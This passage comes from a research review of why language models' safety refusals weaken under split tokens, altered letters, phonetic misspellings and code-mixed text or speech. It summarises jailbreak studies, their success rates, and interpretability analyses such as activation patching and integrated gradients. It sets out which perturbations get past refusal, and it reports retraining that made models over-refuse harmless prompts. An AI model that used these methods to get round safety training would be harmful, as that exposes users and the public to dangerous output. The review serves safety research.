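In the largest experiment, they replaced single letters in HarmBench requests, one at a time, and measured the gap after each of 520,232 replacements on four models. Every replacement changed the tokens, but only 13% to 25% moved the gap by more than one point. Those that did were mostly in words that Gemini had labelled as critical to safety without seeing the gaps. A token change therefore has to affect particular words to weaken refusal.

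Another experiment altered one word at a time, either a safety-critical word or a neutral one, with up to 200 random alterations for each of 200 requests. Its success rate is the share of requests for which at least one altered version got an answer without a refusal phrase.

| Model | Safety-critical word altered | Neutral word altered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.9% | 13.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47.0% | 25.0% |
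| Qwen2.5 72B | 30.4% | 12.1% |
| Qwen3 4B | 34.1% | 16.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 83.1% | 65.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 74.3% | 58.1% |

Altering the safety-critical word worked better on all six models. When Gemini judged whether the answers were harmful, though, the advantage held on only four. It disappeared on Mistral and slightly reversed on Qwen2.5 72B, the only large model in the study. On those two, some of the extra non-refusals were probably harmless answers to requests the model had misunderstood. The experiment can't identify the cause, because altering the safety-critical word both splits it and hides what the request is about.

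In the control that comes closest to isolating the effect of splitting, Li and colleagues used special Unicode characters to add tokens next to the key words without breaking them up. This changed the gap by 0.48 points on average, nearly half the 1.07-point change from inserting ordinary spaces, which do split the words. They ran this control only on Qwen3 4B, and the averages count increases in the gap as well as decreases.

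Li and colleagues also considered whether pretraining alone could explain the result. A model encounters unusual word pieces less often in pretraining, so it may learn weaker associations for them, which would weaken any signal that depends on them. They measured the gap in three models before and after the training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. The gap was 1.6 to 2.6 before this training and 9.0 to 15.7 after. This is good evidence that the later training creates most of the refusal signal. It doesn't rule out the pretraining explanation, because refusal training builds on the representations from pretraining, and if those represent unusual pieces poorly, the refusal signal could fade too.

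### Whether models understand the broken words

Li and colleagues favour a version of mismatched generalization in which a model learns to read messy text during pretraining, but refusal training includes only clean text. They looked for evidence of both claims.

For the second half, Li and colleagues scanned 30,000 examples from three public safety datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF, HH-RLHF and BeaverTails, for digits in place of letters, spaces inside words and erratic capitals. They found no deliberately broken-up prompts. The scanner caught 99% to 100% of artificial examples with digits or capitals. It caught every example with ten inserted spaces, but only 53% of those with six and 30% of those with three. They argue that effective attacks use at least ten, yet their worked example needed eight. The developers of the five models also trained them on private data that may differ from the public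 sets. Because the scan did not look for romanized or code-switched prompts, it doesn't show how often those appear in refusal training.

For the first half, they asked the models to complete a sentence explaining what each of 20 broken-up safety words refers to. Qwen2.5 recovered 60% of the words, Llama 45%, Mistral 40%, Qwen3 35% and Gemma 30%. Four of the five models failed on more than half the words, though Li and colleagues call the results substantial comprehension. The paper gives no rate for lucky guesses. The test was harder than reading a full request, where the other words provide context.

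Experiments with step-by-step reasoning provide better evidence that the meaning survives. When Qwen3 4B reasoned before answering, the success rate of altered requests fell from 5.5% to 1.5%. In the printed examples, the model restores the broken words to their normal spelling in its reasoning and identifies the harm before refusing. Mistral has no built-in reasoning mode, but an instruction to analyse the request first raised its refusal rate from 36% to 62% on 50 altered requests. With the same instruction, Llama's refusal rate fell from 70% to 64%. At least Qwen3 and Mistral, then, could often recover the information needed for refusal from the broken text, but failed to use it when they answered straight away.

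### How activation patching works

To find where in the model the damage occurs, Li and colleagues used activation patching. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains the method with harmless prompts. A researcher runs a model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its internal values, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" and replaces some of the values partway through with the saved ones. If the model now gives *Paris* a higher probability than *Rome*, the replaced values carried information about the landmark.

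Patching values from a normal run into a failing one shows which values are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while patching in the other direction shows which are necessary to maintain it. The two tests can give different results. Suppose a model refuses only if it recognizes both a dangerous object and a request for instructions, and a rewritten prompt hides both. Restoring only one of them wouldn't bring back the refusal, so testing them one at a time this way would miss both, but breaking either one in the normal run would stop the refusal.

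Li and colleagues used the restoring direction. They ran a request in normal spelling, saved the residual stream after each layer at the output position, where the model predicts the first word of its reply, and copied it into the run with the broken-up request, one layer at a time. They scored each patch as follows:

restoration = (gap after patch − gap with broken words) ÷ (normal gap − gap with broken words)

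If the normal gap is 12, the broken gap is −4 and a patch raises it to 8, the patch restores 12 of the 16 points lost, or 75%.

Heimersheim and Nanda describe two ways to misread a patching result. A vector copied at layer 20 contains everything that layers 1 to 19 computed from the normal text, so a successful patch at layer 20 doesn't show that the damage began there. A patch can also appear to help because it disrupts the model, which pushes all the scores closer together. In Li and colleagues' worked example, where the gap fell from 23 to −5, a patch that pushed the gap to zero would count as 18% restoration.

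### Late layers or middle layers

Li and colleagues conclude that the damage occurs in roughly the last 30% of the layers. Their main evidence is a decomposition of the gap, in which they calculated how far each layer's addition to the residual stream pushed the final scores towards refusal words and away from compliance words. These contributions accounted for 65% to 87% of the gap. Most layers pushed towards compliance, but a few late ones outweighed them. In Qwen3 4B, the last layer alone added 53 points.

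The patching results don't fit this conclusion well. The last column of the table below gives the two layers where the amount restored by patching rose most from the previous layer. The margins are 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Number of layers | Layers that push towards refusal words | Best layers for restoring the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 36 | 28–35 | 19 (38% ± 21), 23 (26% ± 19) |
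| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 22–26 | 19 (30% ± 20), 15 (16% ± 16) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 24–30 | 34 (over 100%), 16 (17% ± 16) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 20–31 | 14 (23% ± 18), 13 (18% ± 17) |
| Mistral 7B | 32 | 22–31 | 9 (20% ± 18), 12 (15% ± 16) |

Nine of the ten best layers lie outside the last 30% of the model, and most are near the middle. Only Gemma's layer 34 fits the claim, and its estimate of about 250% is hard to interpret. With 20 prompts per model, the intervals are so wide that the order of the layers is uncertain, and several of the effects could be close to zero.

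The two methods measure different things. The decomposition counts only what each layer adds directly to the scores of refusal and compliance words. If a middle layer detects that a request is harmful and a late layer turns that signal into *Sorry*, the decomposition attributes the effect to the late layer. The results are therefore compatible with the middle layers largely determining whether the model refuses and the late layers producing the words of the refusal. In that case, splitting words could weaken refusal well before the layers where the decomposition registers the effect.

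Another patching run in the same paper adds to the doubt. In Llama, patches restored on average 105% of the gap in layers 1 to 4, 73% in layers 13 to 16, 17% in layers 17 to 20 and 4% in layers 25 to 28. The paper says the patches replaced the vector at the output position. If so, the late ones should have restored nearly everything, because the model computes its scores from that vector. The figures would make sense if the patches covered the tokens of the request instead, because late patches would then come after the information had moved to the output position. On that reading, most of the information moves near the middle of Llama and Mistral, but only in the last few layers of Qwen2.5.

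Studies of normally spelled prompts also suggest that refusal is determined earlier, at least in some models. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that patches removing harmful content from a Llama model's internal values lowered refusal at layers 8, 12 and 14. They had no clear effect at layer 16, which suggests that refusal was already determined by then. In OLMo, the same kind of patch still lowered refusal strongly at layer 16. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) finds that the harm signal in a multilingual model has its greatest causal effect around layers 11 and 12, and that the model writes the refusal later. Strengthening that signal once, at layer 10, had no lasting effect on the first word of the reply, but strengthening it again for every word the model generated recovered 65% of the lost refusal. If other models work this way, a measure based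 on the first word, such as the logit gap, misses part of how refusal happens.

Some evidence does favour late layers. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) patched single attention heads, the units that carry information between token positions, in a Llama model that was wrongly refusing harmless prompts. The few patches that turned a refusal into an answer were concentrated in late layers. But patching even the best heads did this in only 3 of 49 cases, and a yes-or-no measure misses components that weaken refusal without ending it.

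Li and colleagues also checked whether models pay less attention to safety words that have been split up. In the late layers, attention from the output position to these words fell by 11% to 29% in the Qwen and Gemma models, but rose by 9% in Llama and 18% in Mistral. The gap collapsed in all five models, so reduced attention can't be the general cause.

### Retraining on broken-up words

If refusal training fails because it contains only clean text, adding requests with broken-up words should fix it. Li and colleagues tested this with two training methods. Supervised training shows the model a prompt and the refusal it should give. Preference training shows it a good and a bad answer to the same prompt and makes the good one more likely. In the main comparison, they broke up words in half of the harmful training prompts.

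They then tested 200 harmful requests, each with up to 200 altered versions. The success rate is the share of requests that produced an answer Gemini judged at least partly harmful. They checked for excessive caution with 250 harmless prompts that superficially resemble harmful ones. They also repeated the space test on harmful and harmless prompts that the model would refuse. A targeted repair would make harmful requests hard to flip and leave the result for harmless ones unchanged. All figures are percentages.

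| Model | Added training | Success rate | Harmless prompts refused | Gap flips, harmful | Gap flips, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | none | 37.0 | 7.2 | 65.3 | 68.4 |
| | supervised | 6.0 | 66.8 | 10.0 | 0.0 |
| | preference | 35.5 | 7.2 | 73.5 | 65.0 |
| Mistral 7B | none | 35.0 | 11.2 | 94.0 | 95.5 |
| | supervised | 30.5 | 30.4 | 22.0 | 4.0 |
| | preference | 28.0 | 10.8 | 90.0 | 90.9 |
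| Gemma 3 4B | none | 14.0 | 6.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| | supervised | 1.5 | 66.8 | 6.0 | 13.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | none | 8.0 | 4.4 | 68.8 | 76.9 |
| | supervised | 8.5 | 32.4 | 36.0 | 44.0 |
| | preference | 11.0 | 3.6 | 68.8 | 76.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | none | 8.5 | 8.0 | 78.7 | 63.6 |
| | supervised | 7.5 | 13.6 | 55.1 | 66.7 |
| | preference | 11.0 | 8.0 | 80.8 | 77.3 |

Supervised training made the gap hard to flip in three of the five families, Llama, Mistral and Gemma, but it did so for harmless prompts as well as harmful ones. Llama and Gemma went from refusing about 7% of harmless prompts to two-thirds. These models had become more likely to refuse in general, but no better at recognizing harm in broken text. In Mistral, the success rate hardly fell even though far fewer gaps flipped, which is another sign that the gap and the final answer can diverge.

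Training on normally spelled prompts had nearly the same effect. In Llama, this supervised training cut the flip rate for harmful requests by 49 points, compared with 55 points for training that included broken-up words. The model refused about 67% of harmless prompts in both cases. The broken-up examples therefore seem to have contributed little, which fits poorly with the view that refusal is weak because training lacks them.

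Preference training avoided the excessive refusals but gave no stable improvement. Its best result was a drop in the success rate on Mistral from 35% to 28%. When Li and colleagues repeated the training four times on a smaller set of examples, changing only the random seed, the rates were 37%, 25%, 22% and 20%. Repeated runs on Llama and Qwen2.5 showed no reliable gain. Differences of this size are also hard to trust because the success rates from three AI judges grading the same answers differed by up to 18 percentage points.

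All this training adjusted only a small set of added weights (LoRA), so more extensive retraining might do better. Ghosh and Jyothi found a similar limit on ordinary questions. They trained Qwen3 8B on English examples with many different token splits, and its accuracy on randomly split questions in many languages rose from 71.8% to 74.8%. Accuracy on normally split questions rose about as much, so the model still lost between 8% and 9% of its score when the splits were unusual.

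### The same text with different tokens

Inserting spaces or altering letters changes the text itself. In *Adversarial Tokenization*, Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck (2025) kept the text of harmful requests the same and changed only how it was split into tokens. Three open models gave more harmful answers to these requests while largely retaining the requests' meaning.

This is the cleanest evidence that token boundaries can affect refusal by themselves. It is limited to English, as Ghosh and Jyothi point out. Unusual splits reduce performance on ordinary tasks more in other languages, so the effect on refusal could also be larger there.

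Ordinary typing never produces these alternative splits, so the result matters less for people who type mixed or romanized messages. No experiment described here shows how much the tokens themselves weaken refusal of a code-switched or romanized request.

### Code-switched speech

Speech offers a way to test language mixing without a text tokenizer. In *SpeechJBB*, Ceccatelli, Jeon and Adelani (2026) turned 100 harmful requests and 100 matching harmless ones into synthetic speech in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish, and in all ten pairings of these languages. They gave the recordings to nine models. Eight processed the sound directly, but Audio Flamingo 3 first transcribed it into text, so its input still passed through a text tokenizer.

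OpenAI's GPT-4.1 sorted the answers into refusals, off-topic replies and answers that at least partly complied, which count as successes. The averages across the nine models, in per cent, were:

| Speech | Harmful: refused | Harmful: off-topic | Harmful: success | Harmless: refused | Harmless: carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One language | 81.5 | 2.0 | 16.4 | 24.6 | 70.9 |
| English and another language | 79.3 | 3.7 | 17.0 | 24.8 | 67.6 |
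| Two languages other than English | 69.8 | 9.3 | 20.9 | 27.3 | 55.7 |

Mixing English with another language barely changed refusal, but mixing two non-English languages lowered refusal of harmful requests by 12 percentage points. Refusal of harmless requests rose slightly, so the models had not become more willing to answer in general. The gap between the two refusal rates narrowed from 57 to 42 points.

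Harmful answers became more common with mixed speech, even though the models understood it less well and carried out fewer of the harmless requests. Poorer understanding alone should have made harmful answers rarer, and Ceccatelli and colleagues conclude that safety itself had weakened. Voxtral, a model from Mistral, shows this most clearly. With two non-English languages, it carried out 68.5% of the harmless requests and complied with 49.8% of the harmful ones. SALMoNN, another audio model, became less likely to comply with harmful requests, with its rate falling from 24.8% to 10.7%, but it also carried out only 12.7% of the harmless requests in the same condition.

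Part of the increase may come not from mixing languages but from including English, which usually had the lowest success rate, in the single-language average. A fairer baseline for the non-English pairs would be French, German, Italian and Spanish spoken on their own, which Ceccatelli and colleagues report also had some of the highest success rates. Human annotators agreed with GPT-4.1 least often on the non-English pairs (77% of the time), although most disagreements were about whether an answer was off-topic or harmful, not whether it was a refusal.

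Even so, refusal weakened in most of the models that had no text tokens to split. A model can therefore refuse less often outside English even when no written words are split, though splitting may add to the problem in text. Speech can cause a similar problem, since a model can misrecognize a word or receive an unfamiliar rendering of it, but the study did not examine the models' internals to see whether this happened.

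## Which words the model gives weight to in a mixed-language prompt

Refusal can weaken in speech, where there are no written words to split, so part of the cause may lie in how a model uses the words of a request after reading them. Attribution methods try to measure this by scoring each input token's contribution to an output. Two research teams applied one such method, integrated gradients, to code-switched prompts. Both found cases where the words that signal harm lost weight, but they disagree on whether ordinary mixing is enough to cause this.

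### How integrated gradients works

A gradient measures how much an output score would change if one input number changed slightly, so it can miss inputs that matter a great deal. Suppose a score rises from 0 to 1 as an input *x* goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1 for any larger *x*. At *x* = 2 the gradient is zero, because a small change in *x* doesn't change the score, even though the score would be 0 if *x* were 0.

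Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, solved this problem with integrated gradients. The method starts from a baseline that stands for the absence of input, moves in a straight line to the real input, and adds up the gradients along the way:

attribution of input *i* = (*x*ᵢ − *x′*ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*F*(*x′* + α(*x* − *x′*)) / ∂*x*ᵢ dα

Here *F* is the output score to explain, *x* is the input, *x′* is the baseline, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the example above, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the rest. Multiplying the average gradient, 0.5, by the distance from the baseline, 2, gives *x* an attribution of 1, which is the whole change in the score.

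For text, the usual baseline replaces every token's embedding with zeros. Researchers add up the attributions of all the numbers in an embedding to get one score per token. All the attributions should add up to the difference between the output score for the real input and the output score for the baseline. A program approximates the integral with 20 to 300 gradients, and researchers can check the approximation by comparing the total attribution with this difference.

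One early demonstration used a model that sorts questions by the type of answer they need. The attributions showed that *how many* correctly pushed the model towards a number, but also that the name *charles* pushed it towards a yes-or-no answer because of an accident in its training data.

Integrated gradients divides credit among words but doesn't show how the words work together, a limit that Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose an output score equals the smaller of two inputs, 1 and 3. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the input of 1, while a method based on Shapley values splits the credit equally. Refusal may well depend on combinations of words in a similar way.

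The original integrated gradients paper argued that the method is the only one with certain desirable mathematical properties. Other researchers found counterexamples, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) supplied corrected proofs. These proofs concern the mathematics of the scores and can't show that a high-scoring word caused a refusal.

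### Ten languages mixed with English

Banerjee, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Attributional Safety Failures in Large Language Models under Code-Mixed Perturbations*, rewrote harmful English questions as mixtures of English with Arabic, Bengali, Chinese, German, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese, Russian or Spanish. The other language supplied the grammar and about 60% of the content. The team used 814 questions on themes considered harmful in most cultures and about 300 on topics sensitive in a particular culture, such as caste in India.

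Three open models answered both versions. GPT-4o labelled each answer as harmful or not, and the success rate is the share of answers labelled harmful. The averages over the ten languages, in per cent, were:

| Model | General questions: English | General questions: mixed | Culture-specific: English | Culture-specific: mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi (4B) | 9.2 | 67.6 | 36.6 | 68.7 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 27.8 | 49.1 | 74.8 | 84.1 |
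| Mistral (7B) | 18.2 | 72.1 | 74.2 | 84.7 |

Mixing languages raised the attack success rate on the general questions by 21 to 58 percentage points. The rate could not rise as much on the culture-specific questions, because Llama and Mistral already gave harmful answers to about three-quarters of them in English.

Native speakers checked a sample of the labels and disagreed with GPT-4o on 17% of those in Hindi and 20% of those in Bengali. Errors of that size could account for Llama's small increases in Spanish (22% to 27%) and Portuguese (24% to 30%), but are unlikely to explain Phi's sevenfold rise. Every English rate for the general questions corresponds to a whole number of answers out of 74, but most of the mixed-language rates do not. The English and mixed-language rates may therefore be based on different numbers of answers, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

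The differences between languages don't fit the fragmentation explanation. Averaged over the three models, the success rate on general questions was 70% for German mixtures, 71% for Hindi and 54% for Korean. German uses Latin letters and shares many word forms with English, yet it weakened refusal about as much as Hindi did, and Korean had the lowest rate of the ten languages. Banerjee and colleagues did not test the ten languages on their own, so their figures can't separate the effect of mixing from that of the other language.

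### Rank-inverse scores and saliency drift

To find out why the mixed questions succeeded, Banerjee and colleagues calculated integrated gradients for the words of each general question. Raw attributions are hard to compare between prompts of different lengths, so they ranked the words by attribution and used the inverse of the rank:

rank-inverse score = 1 ÷ rank

The top word scores 1, the next 0.5 and the tenth 0.1. They then measured what they call saliency drift:

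drift = score of the English word − score of its counterpart in the mixed prompt

Suppose a user asks how to clean a kitchen. If *kitchen* ranks first in the English question and *rasoighar* ranks fourth in a Hindi–English version, their scores are 1 and 0.25, and the drift is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. A positive drift means that the word has less weight in the mixed-language version.

The measure depends heavily on the top few ranks. A word that falls from first to second has a drift of 0.5, while one that falls from fifth to twentieth has a drift of only 0.15. The measure also ignores the size of the attributions, so two words with nearly equal influence can get very different scores.

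The paper's main example compares words' attribution scores on a scale from 0 to 1. The English word for damage scored 0.92, and its Hindi counterpart, *nuksan*, scored 0.33. The scores for two other loaded words fell by about 0.5 each, while the neutral word *sites* stayed almost the same, at 0.51 and 0.52. Mistral deflected the English question but gave a harmful answer to the mixed one.

Both of those other loaded words kept their normal English spelling in the mixed prompt, so the tokenizer had no new spelling to break up. If their loss of weight is real, fragmentation can't be the cause. The example is flawed, however, because the paper's text lists *waste* among the top English words with a score of 0.79, but the table gives that score to a different word. The two prompts may not be translations of the same question.

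Banerjee and colleagues then sorted the questions by outcome. Words that signal harm fell far in rank when the English answer was safe and the mixed-language answer was harmful, but their ranks changed little when both answers were harmful or both were safe. They conclude that mixing languages makes the model give less weight to these words, which leads to the harmful answer.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The scores explain the answer the model gave, which was safe for the English question and harmful for the mixed one. Loaded words could lose rank because the answer changed, in which case the drift would be a result of the failed refusal, not its cause. Questions with the same outcome in both versions would show less drift anyway, because the scores explain similar answers.

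*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) applies integrated gradients to ordinary factual questions and shows how much the weight given to each word depends on the output being explained. Explaining the same answer token by its log-probability instead of its raw score reordered the prompt words considerably, with a rank correlation of 0.57. When words the model had already generated could also receive credit, they received 29% of it, compared with 25% for the user's question. Explaining a harmful answer instead of a refusal changes the output far more than switching from raw score to log-probability does.

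Matching words between languages adds uncertainty. The drift formula assumes every English word has exactly one counterpart, but the English verb *wait* becomes two words in Hindi, *intezaar karna*. The paper gives no rule for such cases, or for combining the scores of a word that splits into several tokens. The example also starts from the words that scored highest in English, and words picked for a high score tend to score lower on a second measurement, even if nothing important has changed.

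### Translating only some of the words

A further experiment in the same study changed the prompts themselves. Banerjee and colleagues used Perspective, an automatic toxicity scorer, to find how much each word added to the toxicity of an English question. They translated only the most toxic words, left the rest in English, and asked the model to answer in mixed language. The success rates for Mistral in two of the languages, with its rates for the untouched English questions and the fully mixed ones, were:

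| Other language | English question | Most toxic word translated | Two most toxic words translated | Fully mixed question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 20% | 28% | 18% | 64% |
| Spanish | 19% | 51% | 39% | 76% |

Translating up to six words made little further difference. Translating only the most toxic words lowered the success rate sharply compared with full mixing, and in Bengali brought it back to about the English level.

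They then left the most toxic words in English and translated one to five milder words between the 20th and 60th percentiles of toxicity. Success averaged 64% to 65% across the languages, not far below the 72% for fully mixed questions.

In this test, Mistral gave harmful answers to most questions in which the toxic words were still in English. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the model refused because it detected certain English words, since translating those words should then remove most of the refusals and translating the words around them should do little. Banerjee and colleagues infer that refusal depends more on the context around toxic words than on the words themselves.

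Some of the difference may come from translation changing the question. In one of the paper's examples, a hostile English label became an everyday Bengali word for a mad person, and the model's answer used it in that sense. A milder question is less likely to draw an answer that GPT-4o labels harmful.

The paper also reports no run that added the request for a mixed-language answer to an unchanged English question, which would have been an important control. When a single mild word was translated, the success rate was more than three times Mistral's English average of 18%, which is surprising for such a small edit. The request might have caused much of that rise. The comparison between toxic and mild words is more secure, since both sets of prompts included the request.

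By contrast, Zhou and colleagues, testing Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Li and colleagues, using English prompts, weakened refusal more by changing the harmful content than by changing other words. Success rates were also high in a benchmark that translated only the harmful span. The replacement test is good evidence that loaded words don't fully explain the Mistral results, but it doesn't establish that context matters more in general.

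### Ordinary mixing and misspelled words

Aswal and Jaiswal (2025), in *Code-Mixed Phonetic Perturbations for Red-Teaming LLMs*, tested the effects of language mixing and misspelling separately. They prepared 460 harmful requests in three versions: English, romanized Hindi mixed with English, and the same kind of mixture with sensitive words spelled by sound, such as *dezain* for *design*. They ran each version on four models at six temperature settings, which control how random the output is.

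GPT-4o mini graded the answers. The success rate is the share it judged harmful. Relevance is the share of answers, leaving out refusals, that addressed the original request. Without any added jailbreak text, the results in per cent were:

| Model | Success: English | Success: mixed | Success: mixed and misspelled | Relevance: English | Relevance: mixed | Relevance: mixed and misspelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
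| GPT-4o mini | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 | 99 | 99 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 6 | 34 | 63 | 99 | 98 | 95 |
| Gemma 1.1 (7B) | 24 | 65 | 55 | 98 | 89 | 65 |
| Mistral (7B) | 68 | 74 | 68 | 99 | 94 | 74 |

Mixing languages without misspelling raised attack success on all four models. Adding misspellings raised it further only on GPT-4o mini and Llama, whose answers stayed relevant. On Gemma and Mistral, relevance fell by at least 20 points and attack success fell slightly. A misspelling can keep a word from triggering refusal, but the model gives a harmful answer only if it can still interpret the word.

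The relevance scores also indicate that Llama understands everyday mixing much better than an extreme mixture. When Aswal and Jaiswal put the same requests into many languages at once, in the style of Yoo and colleagues, only 43% of Llama's answers were relevant, compared with 98% for Hindi–English. Relevance is measured only on the requests Llama answered, and it refused most of the English ones, so its English score is based on relatively few answers.

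Aswal and Jaiswal ran their attribution analysis on Llama. For every version of the prompt, they explained the same output, a refusal that began with words such as "I cannot provide". Because this output doesn't change with the prompt, the analysis avoids the main problem in the drift measurements. They calculated scores at the embeddings and at layers 1, 8 and 16 of the model's 32 layers.

In the English version of Aswal and Jaiswal's printed example, the sensitive words contributed strongly to the refusal. In the ordinary mixed-language version, the sensitive words left in English kept their high contribution scores. In the misspelled version, the tokenizer split the sensitive words into unfamiliar pieces, which had low scores. Aswal and Jaiswal conclude that misspelling weakens refusal by changing the tokens, and that ordinary mixing may not be enough.

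A loss of weight on the sensitive English words may not fully explain the paper's results. Ordinary mixing alone raised the success rate against Llama from 6% to 34%, about half of the total rise to 63%. If those words keep their weight in ordinary mixtures, the first half of the rise must have another cause.

The analysis left out most of the mixed prompts that succeeded, so the sensitive words may still lose weight in those. Aswal and Jaiswal kept only requests on which ordinary mixing succeeded at most a third of the time and misspelling succeeded at least half the time. They therefore looked mainly at mixed prompts that the model refused, where one would expect the sensitive words to keep their influence.

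Choosing examples by outcome may also explain why the two studies disagree. Banerjee and colleagues found that loaded words lost weight in ordinary mixtures that drew harmful answers, while Aswal and Jaiswal found that these words kept their weight in ordinary mixtures that mostly did not draw such answers. In both studies, the weight on these words is associated with whether the model refuses. The weight could cause the refusal, or some other factor could determine both.

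The misspelled prompts differ from the ordinary mixtures in wording as well as spelling. In the printed example, the misspelled version also replaces one sensitive English word and several neutral ones with Hindi. This extra translation could partly explain the lower scores.

Aswal and Jaiswal's chart may exaggerate the loss because it leaves out every token with a score between −0.2 and 0.2. Suppose a word scores 0.5 as one token. If the tokenizer instead splits it into five pieces that score 0.1 each, the word contributes just as much, but none of its pieces appear on the chart. Adding up the scores of each word's pieces before comparing versions would correct for this.

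### Checking attribution against behaviour

A direct way to check an attribution is to keep only the highest-scoring words and see whether the output stays the same. Basu and Chakraborty (2026) did this in *ICE* with seven models on tasks such as classifying film reviews, keeping the top fifth of the tokens and comparing them with random sets of the same size. In 18 of 56 English tests, the top-scoring tokens preserved the model's prediction less well than random ones. In one review that called a film gorgeous and seductive, gradients highlighted *a* and *movie*.

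Most of these failures came from simple gradients, and Basu and Chakraborty did not test integrated gradients or refusals. Their results still show why a plausible chart isn't enough to establish which words the model gives weight to. The outcome also depended on how they removed the other words. In Hindi, when they replaced those words instead of deleting them, the tokens that Llama 3.1 attended to most beat random ones only 35% of the time. They add that splitting a word into tokens dilutes its score across them, a particular concern for romanized text. Neither study of code-switching compared its highlighted words with random ones.

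Even an accurate ranking of a prompt's words by weight may be a poor guide to whether a model refuses. *First Token Matters* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applied integrated gradients to reasoning models and to ordinary chat models from the same families. The reasoning models complied with harmful requests more often, even though harmful words ranked higher in them than in the chat models. On requests that drew harmful output, the first harmful word ranked 3.7 on average in the reasoning models and 5.6 in the chat models.

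The size of the scores gave a different result. In the reasoning models, the strongest instruction or formatting token had 3.5 times the attribution of the strongest harmful word, compared with 2.2 times in the chat models. A harmful word can therefore rank near the top and still have much less influence than the words around it, which the rank-inverse score would not show. A weakness of comparing the two groups of models is that Yang and colleagues explained a different leaning in each, towards "Okay" in the reasoning models and towards "Sorry" in the chat models.

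Some evidence supports a role for individual words in refusals, at least in English. Models sometimes refuse harmless requests that contain an alarming word. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (Yuan, Nie and colleagues, 2025) tested models on questions such as how to strangle a tangled mess of Christmas lights, and Qwen2-VL refused 40% of the questions of this type. Human annotators marked the words they thought likely to trigger a refusal. On Llama 3.1 8B, two methods that score each word's influence on the output identified these words with accuracies of 0.76 (integrated gradients) and 0.82 (SHAP, which is based on Shapley values). The match with human judgment makes the scores more credible, but people can be wrong about which words affect a model.

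Agreement between attribution methods doesn't prove that they are right either. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, compared attributions for features inside a small model with the effect of removing or strengthening those features. They conclude that how well a method ranks features by importance is separate from how well it predicts the direction of their effects, and that researchers need to test both by intervention.

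Yuan and colleagues came closer to such a test for refusal when they reduced four Llama models' attention to the words SHAP had flagged and slightly lowered some of the output scores. Llama 2 13B then answered 96% of the harmless requests, up from 87%, but also complied with 44% of the harmful ones, up from 29%. The weight on particular words can apparently influence refusal in English, although the change to the output scores may account for part of the effect. Neither Banerjee and colleagues nor Aswal and Jaiswal attempted the corresponding test for code-switching, which would restore the weight of the sensitive words in a mixed prompt and check whether the refusal returns.

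## How models represent romanized and mixed-language text

Restoring a sensitive word's weight could bring back refusal only if the model still represents the word similarly when it is written in another script or mixed with another language. Four studies from 2025 and 2026 compared a model's internal values across scripts. Some of their conclusions seem to contradict each other, and none tested harmful requests.

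### The logit lens

A model normally converts only its final vector into scores for the next token, by multiplying the vector by a fixed matrix *U*. The logit lens, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the same matrix after an earlier layer:

scores at layer *n* = *U* × (vector after layer *n*)

The top-scoring tokens show roughly what the model would write if it stopped at that layer.

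Saji, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *RomanLens*, used the logit lens on Llama 2 7B while it translated the French *porte* ("door") into Hindi. The model's answer was in Devanagari, but between layers 20 and 29 the lens also showed pieces of the romanized word *darwaza*, such as *aza*. Saji and colleagues call this latent romanization, and they then looked for it in the last ten layers of Gemma 2 9B, counting any romanized piece with a probability above 10%. It appeared in Hindi, Gujarati, Tamil, Telugu, Malayalam and Georgian, but not in Chinese. In most languages it was rare at the start of a word (at most 1% of cases) and more common at the last token (up to 20%).

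These results concern the word a model is about to write, so they don't show how it reads a romanized request. The lens can also be unreliable, especially in early layers, because the model isn't trained to make its intermediate vectors readable through this matrix. In *The Latin Substrate*, Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026) treat a reading as a sign of what can be decoded from a layer, not as evidence that the model uses that information.

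### The same output from either script

Saji and colleagues used activation patching to gather evidence about input. They saved the vectors at the last token of a word in one translation prompt, such as the word for "elephant". They then used these vectors to replace those of a different word, such as "sun", in another prompt, from a chosen layer onwards.

They did this in Gemma 2 9B with Hindi words, written once in Devanagari and once in Latin letters, and copied the vectors into a Malayalam-to-Italian translation prompt. For each starting layer, they measured how likely the model was to give the copied concept in Italian. The curves for the two scripts were nearly the same. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, which is zero for identical distributions, stayed below 0.01, even when they averaged the vectors from several Indian languages.

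Saji and colleagues conclude that models encode concepts similarly in both scripts. Their test shows only that vectors from either script lead to the same output, and different vectors could also produce the same output. The test used common words and included five worked examples in each prompt. The curves are averages over 200 cases, so they could hide individual words that the model handles well in only one script.

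### Separate units for romanized text

Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) reached a very different conclusion in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*. They searched Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters and Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion for units that respond mainly to one language. A unit is either a neuron or a feature from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal values into simpler parts.

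For each unit, they measured how often it was active in each language, scaled these rates to add up to 1, and calculated their entropy:

entropy = −Σ *p* log *p*

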